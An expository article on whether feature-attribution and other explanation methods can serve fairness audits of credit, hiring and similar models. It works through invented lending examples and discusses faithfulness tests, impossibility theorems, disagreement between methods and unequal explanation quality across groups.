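# Using explanations of model predictions to detect bias: what a method must satisfy and where current methods fall short

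## What does a fairness auditor want from an explanation, and which methods are on offer?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to score people, for example on how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, how well a candidate fits a job, or how likely a defendant is to offend again. A fairness audit checks such a model for bias by examining its dependence on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or religion that should not affect decisions. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation that builds or runs the model (the audited organisation); external auditors, who work for a firm it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom it did not hire.

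An audit can start by counting decisions. Write $A$ for the protected attribute and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's decision, with $\hat{Y}=1$ the favourable one. Demographic parity is the condition that every group gets the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b) \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap. It is one kind of disparity, a word that covers any difference between groups in how often the model gives the favourable decision or in its error rates. Error rates need a further variable, the true outcome $Y$, for instance whether the applicant would in fact repay. Equalized odds is the condition that the approval rate

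$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

is the same for every group $a$, both among people who would repay ($y=1$) and among people who would not ($y=0$). Equal opportunity is the same condition for $y=1$ only, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Predictive parity turns the conditional round: among the people whom the model approves, the same share of each group should repay. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set these definitions side by side, together with an awkward theorem. When groups differ in how often $Y=1$, no model can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (a score of 70% meaning a 70% chance in every group) all at once. An auditor therefore has to pick a measure before there is anything to find.

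New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, works entirely at this level. It requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur describe, the city's rules require selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, normally computed from records of past use. The auditor may look further but doesn't have to, and no one has to explain individual decisions.

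A disparity has many possible causes. Suppose applicants of one race get fewer loans. The model may use race as an input. It may use a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode can about race. Or it may rely on income, which differs between the groups, and the lender may have a good defence for that. These cases need different repairs, and the law may treat them differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that even proof that race influenced a decision does not establish illegal discrimination, because there may be mitigating factors.

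A model can also reach the same decision about two people for different reasons, depending on their group. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it weighs debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. An auditor who only counts approvals would miss this difference.

Explanations of individual predictions are supposed to show why a model made them, and in one well-known case they did. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction then showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those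 were in the "Atheism" class. The accuracy figure gave no sign of this problem. A fairness auditor hopes that explanations will likewise reveal when a model relies on race or sex.

### A lender with two features

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A lender's model takes two features, race and postcode, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two features match for 90% of applicants. The model approves an applicant exactly when postcode = 1.

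| Race | Postcode | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | refuse |

Postcode is a strong proxy for race here, since learning that an applicant's postcode is 1 raises the probability that their race is 1 from 50% to 90%. The approval rates of the two races therefore differ widely, even though the model does not use race. All this is visible in the table, but a real model with dozens or hundreds of inputs has no such table to read, so the auditor has to estimate what the decisions depend on. The applicant whose decision is explained below has both features at 1 and gets the loan.

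### Removing features: LIME and SHAP

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by simulating the removal of features and recording how the model's output changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they record, and how they summarise the changes as one number per feature.

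Removing a feature is difficult because most models need a value for every input. Some methods insert a default value such as zero, others average the model's output over values drawn from data, and a few train a separate model without the feature. Much of the disagreement over attribution methods is about which of these substitutes for actual removal is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs on altered copies of one input.

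1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can understand: the words of a text, the patches of an image, the features of an applicant.
2. Make altered copies by switching off components at random. In a text, words disappear; in an image, patches turn grey.
3. Query the model on every copy and record the output $f(z)$.
4. Give each copy $z$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original $x$, namely $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$.
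5. Fit a linear model $g$ with only a few non-zero coefficients, choosing it to make the weighted error $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$ small, where $z'$ is the list of components still present in $z$. The coefficients are the explanation.

If switching a feature off sets it to 0, the approved applicant has four possible copies. The model approves the two that keep postcode at 1 and refuses the other two. A linear model with coefficient 1 on postcode and 0 on race reproduces all four decisions exactly, so the weights in step 4 make no difference.

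For real models, a straight line fits only approximately, and the coefficients change with the width $\sigma$ and the sample of altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and giving the user that figure with the explanation.

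SHAP is a family of methods that divide a prediction among the features by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

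$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average of what feature $i$ adds over all orderings.

The formula is appealing because it is unique. Lundberg and Lee show that it is the only additive feature attribution with three properties: the attributions plus a base value sum to the prediction; an absent feature has an attribution of zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. But this theorem assumes a fixed $v$. It does not specify what "the output when only $S$ is known" should mean, which again depends on how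 features are removed.

One answer is to keep the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, draw the remaining features from the population without regard to those values, and average the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's values on $S$, and $X_{\bar{S}}$ for random values of everything else. In practice the draws come from the background data, a sample of inputs against which SHAP compares the case. For the approved applicant the four values are:

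- $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$, since the model approves half of all applicants;
- $v(\{\text{race}\}) = 0.5$, since a postcode drawn at random is 1 half the time;
- $v(\{\text{postcode}\}) = 1$, since the model approves whatever race comes up;
- $v(\{\text{race}, \text{postcode}\}) = 1$.

With two features there are two orderings, each with weight 1/2, and so

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.$$

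The two numbers sum to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's result (1) and the average result (0.5). LIME gave postcode a 1 and SHAP gives it 0.5. Both are correct, because LIME compared postcode 1 with postcode 0, while SHAP compared it with the average applicant. A SHAP value means little to a reader who does not know the background data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that zero is the right answer for race. Their example is almost identical to the lender's, with two yes/no features that always agree and a model that uses only one of them. They reason causally that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding facts in the world are related. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the others distributed as they were. Independent draws do this, so a feature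 that the program ignores always gets zero. Lundberg and Lee's own definition draws the missing features from people who share the known values, which can give an ignored feature some of the credit. On either view, the attribution concerns the model's output for one applicant, so a zero for race does not rule out a large gap between the races.

The sum in the Shapley formula runs over every subset of the features, and 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Practical versions therefore estimate it. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, follows the same steps as LIME but changes the weights. With $M$ features, a copy that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

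$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)},$$

which is largest for copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With these weights, and no penalty on the number of coefficients, the regression returns Shapley values.

### Gradients

For neural networks, a different approach is to use the gradient of the output with respect to an input feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The gradient takes little compute but can badly mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient method assigns the feature no importance, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

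Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the full change in the output. In general the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to approximate the integral. The lender's rule is poorly suited to gradient-based attribution because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides. An auditor would have to work with a smooth score behind the decision,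 if there is one.

Sensible explanation methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. This is uncomfortable for an auditor, because if one of the features is a person's sex, the choice of method can change how much of the prediction is attributed to it.

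### Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one in order to explain it. The auditor collects inputs, runs the complex model on them, and trains a small decision tree or a short list of rules to reproduce its predictions, not the true outcomes. A global surrogate imitates the model on the whole dataset, while a local surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, imitates it only around a single case. When the surrogate is a tree, the explanation of a decision is the path from the root to a leaf, for example "income below 20,000 and more than two debts".

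The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same prediction as the model it explains. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses fidelity in this form, among others. A surrogate can have high fidelity without basing its predictions on the same features as the model. For the lender's model, the surrogate "approve when postcode = 1" has a fidelity of 100%. The surrogate "approve when race = 1" has a fidelity of 90%, which many auditors would accept from a simple rule for a complicated model, even though the lender's model ignores race.

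Counterfactual explanations dispense with scores and rules. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in an input for the decision to change. The standard illustration, from Wachter and colleagues, is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such statements automatically, they search for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

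The first term pushes the model's output towards the desired result $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the real person $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The distance $d$ is the sum of the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data. This distance favours answers that change only one or two features, which people can understand.

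One test of the method used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The data are known to produce models biased against black students. For each student, the method looked for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. The final answers for three white students changed only the exam score, while those for two black students changed both the exam score and the student's race, to white.

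That is direct evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, as Wachter and colleagues stress. The explanations of the same network's predictions for the white students did not mention race. In the lending example, a refused applicant with both features at 0 would correctly learn that they would have been approved with postcode 1, but might never connect this with race. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

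Their experiment also produced impossible inputs, a problem that affects most of these methods. In the first version, the search assigned race values such as 0.9 and −0.4, although the feature can only be 0 or 1, and the network still returned predictions for these students. The researchers had to force the value to 0 or 1.

### Who provides the explanation, and how far the auditor can look

Every method above leaves choices open, such as the width $\sigma$, the background data, the baseline, the kind of surrogate or the distance, and it matters who makes them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two situations. In a cooperative context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, so both gain from the most informative explanation they can find. A developer debugging a model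 is in this position, and so, largely, is a company building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it.

In an adversarial context, the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have conflicting interests. For example, a bank that explains a loan refusal to a customer who suspects discrimination knows that the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer whichever explanation is hardest to contest. An auditor may receive similar-looking documents from an honest organisation and from one with something to hide. Bordt and colleagues observe that research on explanation methods mostly assumes cooperation, while legal debate, including debate over rights to an explanation, mostly concerns conflict.

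The auditor's access to the model also matters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines several levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the gradients. Grey-box access lies in between, and "outside-the-box" access covers related material such as training data, source code and the developer's internal test results. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it with permission to inspect every component. They argue that training data alone are a poor substitute for either, because the same data can produce models that differ widely in fairness.

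Which methods an auditor can use depends on their access to the model. LIME, Kernel SHAP and surrogate models need only query access. A search for counterfactuals can also run on queries, though it is faster with gradients. Gradient-based explanation methods require access to the model's internals. SHAP also needs background data, which an outside auditor may have to get from the audited organisation.

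Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, distinguish two demands on any explanation: it should make sense to a person, and it should accurately reflect the model. The second is faithfulness, how far an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. All the methods here do fairly well on the first demand, which is part of the danger, since a clear and wrong explanation persuades people. Before an auditor can treat an explanation as evidence about bias, the method behind it has to meet these requirements:

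- It describes what the model's output really depends on.
- It does so equally well for every group.
- It probes the model on realistic inputs, like those the model meets in use.
- It can reveal biases that nobody suspected.
- It withstands an audited organisation that wants to look fair.

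## Does the explanation describe what the model does, and does it do so equally well for every group?

An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful to the model, as the surrogate "approve when race = 1" showed. A plausible explanation may also be unfaithful. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) use "plausibility" to mean the match between an explanation and the reasons a person would give. Low income is a plausible reason for refusing a loan whether or not the model used income. An auditor who keeps the explanations that make sense and discards the odd ones will tend to discard evidence of bias, since a model that relies on race, or on a strange proxy for it, should produce odd explanations.

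### Deletion tests

Researchers can't check an explanation against the true reasons for a complex model's predictions, because nobody knows those reasons. Instead, they usually test its faithfulness by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. They assume that a large fall means the explanation identified the features that mattered.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, show how testing an explanation by deleting words can go wrong. They deleted the 20% of words in a text that the plain gradient ranked as most important, then did the same with integrated gradients. The score fell by 72.33% and 72.39% respectively, even though the two methods had picked very different words. Deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88.13%. A text with a fifth of its words missing is unlike the texts the model learned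 from, so the score can fall sharply whichever words are deleted. They propose instead training a model step by step to rely on a planted pattern, and checking whether the explanations highlight that pattern more and more.

Attribution methods can also have biases of their own. Kamp and colleagues trained text classifiers on random strings of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the classifiers performed at chance. Over many test inputs, an unbiased method should therefore have given each position the highest attribution about equally often. The plain gradient gave it to some positions far more often than others, in one case to the very start of the text, and other methods applied to the same classifiers were biased towards different positions. Deletion tests did not reveal these biases because their scores were close to zero for every method.

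### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures of faithfulness that need no deletion. Write $f(x)$ for the model's prediction on a case $x$, and $e(x)$ for its explanation. Draw another case $x'$ from $\mu$, the distribution of cases that the model meets in use. Consistency is the probability that $x'$ has the same prediction as $x$, given that it has the same explanation:

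$$m^c(x) = P_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr).$$

Sufficiency is the probability that $x'$ has the same prediction, given that the explanation of $x$ is also true of $x'$, whatever explanation $x'$ itself received:

$$m^s(x) = P_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ is true of } x'\bigr).$$

The lender's model illustrates both. Suppose an explainer cites only each applicant's race. The model approves 90% of the applicants who receive the explanation "race = 1", so the consistency is 0.9 for an approved applicant of race 1 and 0.1 for a refused one. The average over all applicants is 0.82.

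Suppose the explainer gives "race = 1" as the explanation only for approved applicants of race 1, and gives the postcode for everybody else. The model approved everyone who received the explanation "race = 1", so consistency is perfect. But the model refused the 5% of applicants who have race 1 and postcode 0, and sufficiency counts them although they did not receive that explanation. The sufficiency for an approved applicant of race 1 is therefore 45/50, or 0.9, which shows that race alone does not determine the decision.

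Both measures depend on the data as well as the model. If race and postcode matched perfectly in the auditor's sample, the 5% that exposes the false explanation would be missing, and that explanation would score 1 on both measures even though the model had not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting income. They split it into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction by a rule such as "education below a certain level", had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). An auditor should therefore measure faithfulness on the population where the organisation uses the model.

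SHAP has perfect consistency by construction. Its attributions sum to the prediction minus a constant, so two people with identical attributions must have identical predictions. This guarantee is weak, since it would hold even if the scores were assigned to the wrong features, as long as the sum was right. LIME lacks even this guarantee, because two inputs with the same simplified description get the same linear model even if their predictions differ. Sufficiency is hard to apply to either method because it is unclear what it would mean for one person's list of scores to be "true of" someone else.

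Auditors also face a practical limit, because they have nothing to compare if every case gets its own explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can then look identical on any finite sample even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. With SHAP's raw scores, their estimates of consistency on six datasets ranged from 0 to 0.03, because hardly any two cases had the same scores. Rounding the scores to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on the census data but left it at 0 on a dataset of chess positions. Explanations that repeat are easier to check, but checking them can still take many cases. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9, when the true value was 1.

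### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot settle

An auditor often has the narrower question of whether the model's output for a particular person responds to a particular feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of attribution methods, a score near zero does not establish that the feature did not matter.

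The theorem covers any method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the model's output on the case minus its average output on the baseline data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\mu$ now stands for the baseline distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then the attribution of feature $j$ is the one it would get from $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their advocates usually count this in their favour.

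One feature is enough to show the difficulty. Let the feature be uniform on [0, 1] in the baseline data, and let the case be $x = 0.5$. Model A always outputs 0.5. Model B outputs $f(x) = x$. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution, which must equal the output on the case minus the average output:

- for model A, $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$;
- for model B, $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

Model B's output changes whenever the feature changes and model A's never does, yet both get an attribution of zero. The attribution can also be nonzero when small changes to the feature don't affect the output. Model C, for example, outputs 0.5 when $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 everywhere else. Its average output is 0.1, so where it outputs 0.5 the attribution is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$.

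These examples work because the attribution depends on the model's behaviour far from the case. Changing the model there can give the feature any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the case. The argument extends to many features by linearity, because if a model depends on only one of them, that feature gets the same attribution as it would in the one-feature model.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the output does not change when feature $j$ moves by up to some distance $\delta$; the alternative is that it changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The auditor sees only the attribution $\phi$ and applies some rule $h$, where $h(\phi)$ is the probability of reporting that the model responds. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a model that does not respond, and sensitivity is its worst-case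 chance of being right about one that does:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ are the sets of models that satisfy the null and the alternative hypothesis. The theorem is that

$$\text{Spec}(h) + \text{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

for every possible rule. Tossing a coin also achieves a sum of 1. Models A and B show why no rule does better. Both have an attribution of zero, so the rule must treat them alike. If it reports a response with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $1-p$ and about B with probability $p$. The same argument applies to other questions about the model near the case, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score.

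The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must take a range of values around the case, with some of the baseline data lying outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

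Attributions may be more reliable on real models than a worst-case theorem suggests, but Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to doubt this. For the very simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baseline data, they prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, of which five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were image collections. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset in the ordinary way. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which features had a large effect, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to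 random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did much better on some tabular tasks and failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Attributions remain reliable in some settings. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a very small change in a feature, the plain gradient correctly measures the effect on the prediction. An auditor who knows that a lender uses a linear scorecard can therefore trust its attributions far more than those for a neural network.

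### Yes/no features

The theorem is about features with a range of values, so it does not cover a protected attribute coded as 0 or 1, but the same problem can still occur with such an attribute. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example, a model with two unnamed features. Suppose that the first is race and that all four combinations of the features' values are equally common.

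| Race | Second feature | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Consider the person with both features at 1. Changing the second feature leaves the output at 1. Changing race moves it to 1.5. For this person, only race makes a difference on its own. The values that SHAP needs are $v(\emptyset) = 0.75$, $v(\{\text{race}\}) = 1$, $v(\{\text{second}\}) = 1.25$ and $v(\{\text{race, second}\}) = 1$. Hence

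$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{second}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

Race gets a score of zero because learning it raises the expected output in one ordering and lowers it by the same amount in the other. An auditor reading these scores would wrongly conclude that the model did not use race for this person.

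Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP's definition. They propose Shapley values with a different $v$, where $v(S) = 1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, race then gets 1 and the second feature gets 0. On census data, they found an average overlap of 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two scores' rankings of the most important features. Their question is closer than SHAP's to whether a decision depends on race, although a defender of SHAP could reply that it correctly reports average contributions and was never meant to identify which features guarantee a prediction.

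### Querying the model directly

If the auditor wants to know whether the output responds to a feature, the obvious approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this as well. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. Their test makes $n$ queries at random points within distance $\delta$ of the case and reports a response if the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

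$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

A yes/no attribute has only one alternative value to try. In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, an auditor needs only one extra query to find the change from 1 to 1.5 that SHAP misses. The auditor can repeat the query for a sample of applicants to estimate how often race changes the decision, which is more useful than an average attribution.

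Direct querying reveals only what the auditor thinks to test, and some of the altered applicants may be people who could not exist. It also cannot replace a count of decisions, because it would find no effect of race in the lender's model despite the gap in approvals.

### When methods disagree

Auditors who run several explanation methods on the same prediction will often get different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which combined measurements with interviews of data scientists, found that leading methods often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the median correlation between feature rankings from the six methods in the 2022 study was below 0.5, although many people treat these methods as interchangeable.

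Some of this disagreement is harmless, like the different scores that LIME and SHAP gave postcode in the lending example. *GRANITE* (2026) lists two main sources of disagreement, which are how methods divide credit between features that act jointly and how they treat correlated features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then comparing their baselines and their ways of removing features. Unless all of these match, the methods are computing different quantities and need not agree. However, if one method ranks the features differently when run again with the same settings, the method itself is unstable, and the auditor should not use the ranking until it stays the same across runs.

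Explanation methods that agree closely can still be wrong together, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients, with the same baseline data, both give the feature in model B a score of zero. The study also treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust any single explanation without further checks. In experiments by Kamp and colleagues on random text, the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. This gives an auditor some reason to distrust an outlier, but much less reason to trust the methods that agree.

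If one method ranks race first and another ranks it last for the same refusal, the auditor cannot tell from the rankings whether the model used race. Averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning. But the disagreement is a reason to test whether the model used race, which the auditor can do by changing race in the input and running the model again.

Explanations can also conflict because the organisation has retrained its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. When the model is retrained 20 times with only the random seed changed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

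When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that describes each model correctly must therefore flip from one model to the next, and a ranking that never flips must misdescribe some of them. A theorem shows that better engineering cannot remove this conflict, and that the only way to avoid it is to declare the features tied. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more trained models does this, and brought the rate of flips below 1%.

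Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, as proxies are by definition. This seems right for claims about how a lender's models work in general. The problem is less serious for an audit of one fixed model, because SHAP may rank that model's features correctly. But the audit's findings apply only until the lender retrains the model, even if the data and the method stay the same.

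### Explanations that are worse for some groups

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity but much lower fidelity for a small group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants. If a surrogate matches the model's decision for 68% of this group and 98% of everyone else, its overall fidelity is 95%. But for nearly a third of the group, the surrogate predicts a different decision from the model's, so it cannot explain the model's reasons.

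If explanations are less accurate for the group an audit is meant to protect, the errors fall on the cases that matter most. The auditor may miss real bias because the explanations for those people are mostly noise. The auditor may also find bias that isn't there, since some differences between the explanations for two groups may come from the explainer and not from the model.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured such gaps in four settings, for both logistic regression models, which are close to linear, and neural networks. They tested LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for each feature. One of their measures, the maximum fidelity gap from the average, is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest. The gaps for LIME, in percentage points, were as follows.

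| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | two sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | five racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | two sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendant reoffends | two racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gap varies widely and is not always large for neural networks. The largest gap for the global surrogates was 13.5 points, again for the law students.

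Explanations can be least faithful for the majority group, so an auditor can't assume that checking the smallest group is enough. In the income data, LIME's fidelity for the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes and was 6.9 points below the average for the worse-served sex. Both figures can be true only if the worse-served sex makes up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men.

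SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the features. Its attributions always sum to the prediction, a property called completeness, so a surrogate built from them always matches the prediction. The zero gap therefore doesn't show that SHAP credits the right features equally well for each group. When the researchers restricted SHAP to a subset of features, as people often do to keep explanations short, gaps appeared too.

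Fidelity gaps matter especially when the auditor uses a surrogate to judge the model's fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple identity for this case. Let $E(x)$ be the surrogate's prediction and $B(x)$ the model's. Then the surrogate's demographic parity gap differs from the model's by

$$\mathbb{E}[E(x) - B(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[E(x) - B(x) \mid A=0],$$

the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average error. The lender shows what this means. The model approves 90% of race 1 and 10% of race 0, a gap of 80 points. The surrogate "approve when race = 1" approves 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Its fidelity is 90% for both races, so a check of fidelity by group would find nothing wrong, but its errors favour one race and harm the other. An auditor should therefore compare the direction of the errors as well as their number. Errors in the opposite direction would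 make the model look fairer than it is, and Balagopalan and colleagues connect fidelity gaps with fairwashing, the presentation of an unfair model as fair by means of a misleading explanation.

Similar differences occur with text. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability. Much of their data consisted of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Scores differed between male and female texts by a statistically significant amount in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run. In 54.8% of combinations, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally called a small effect. By this stricter standard, the rates ranged from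 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a variant of it, with SHAP at 59% and LIME at 57%.

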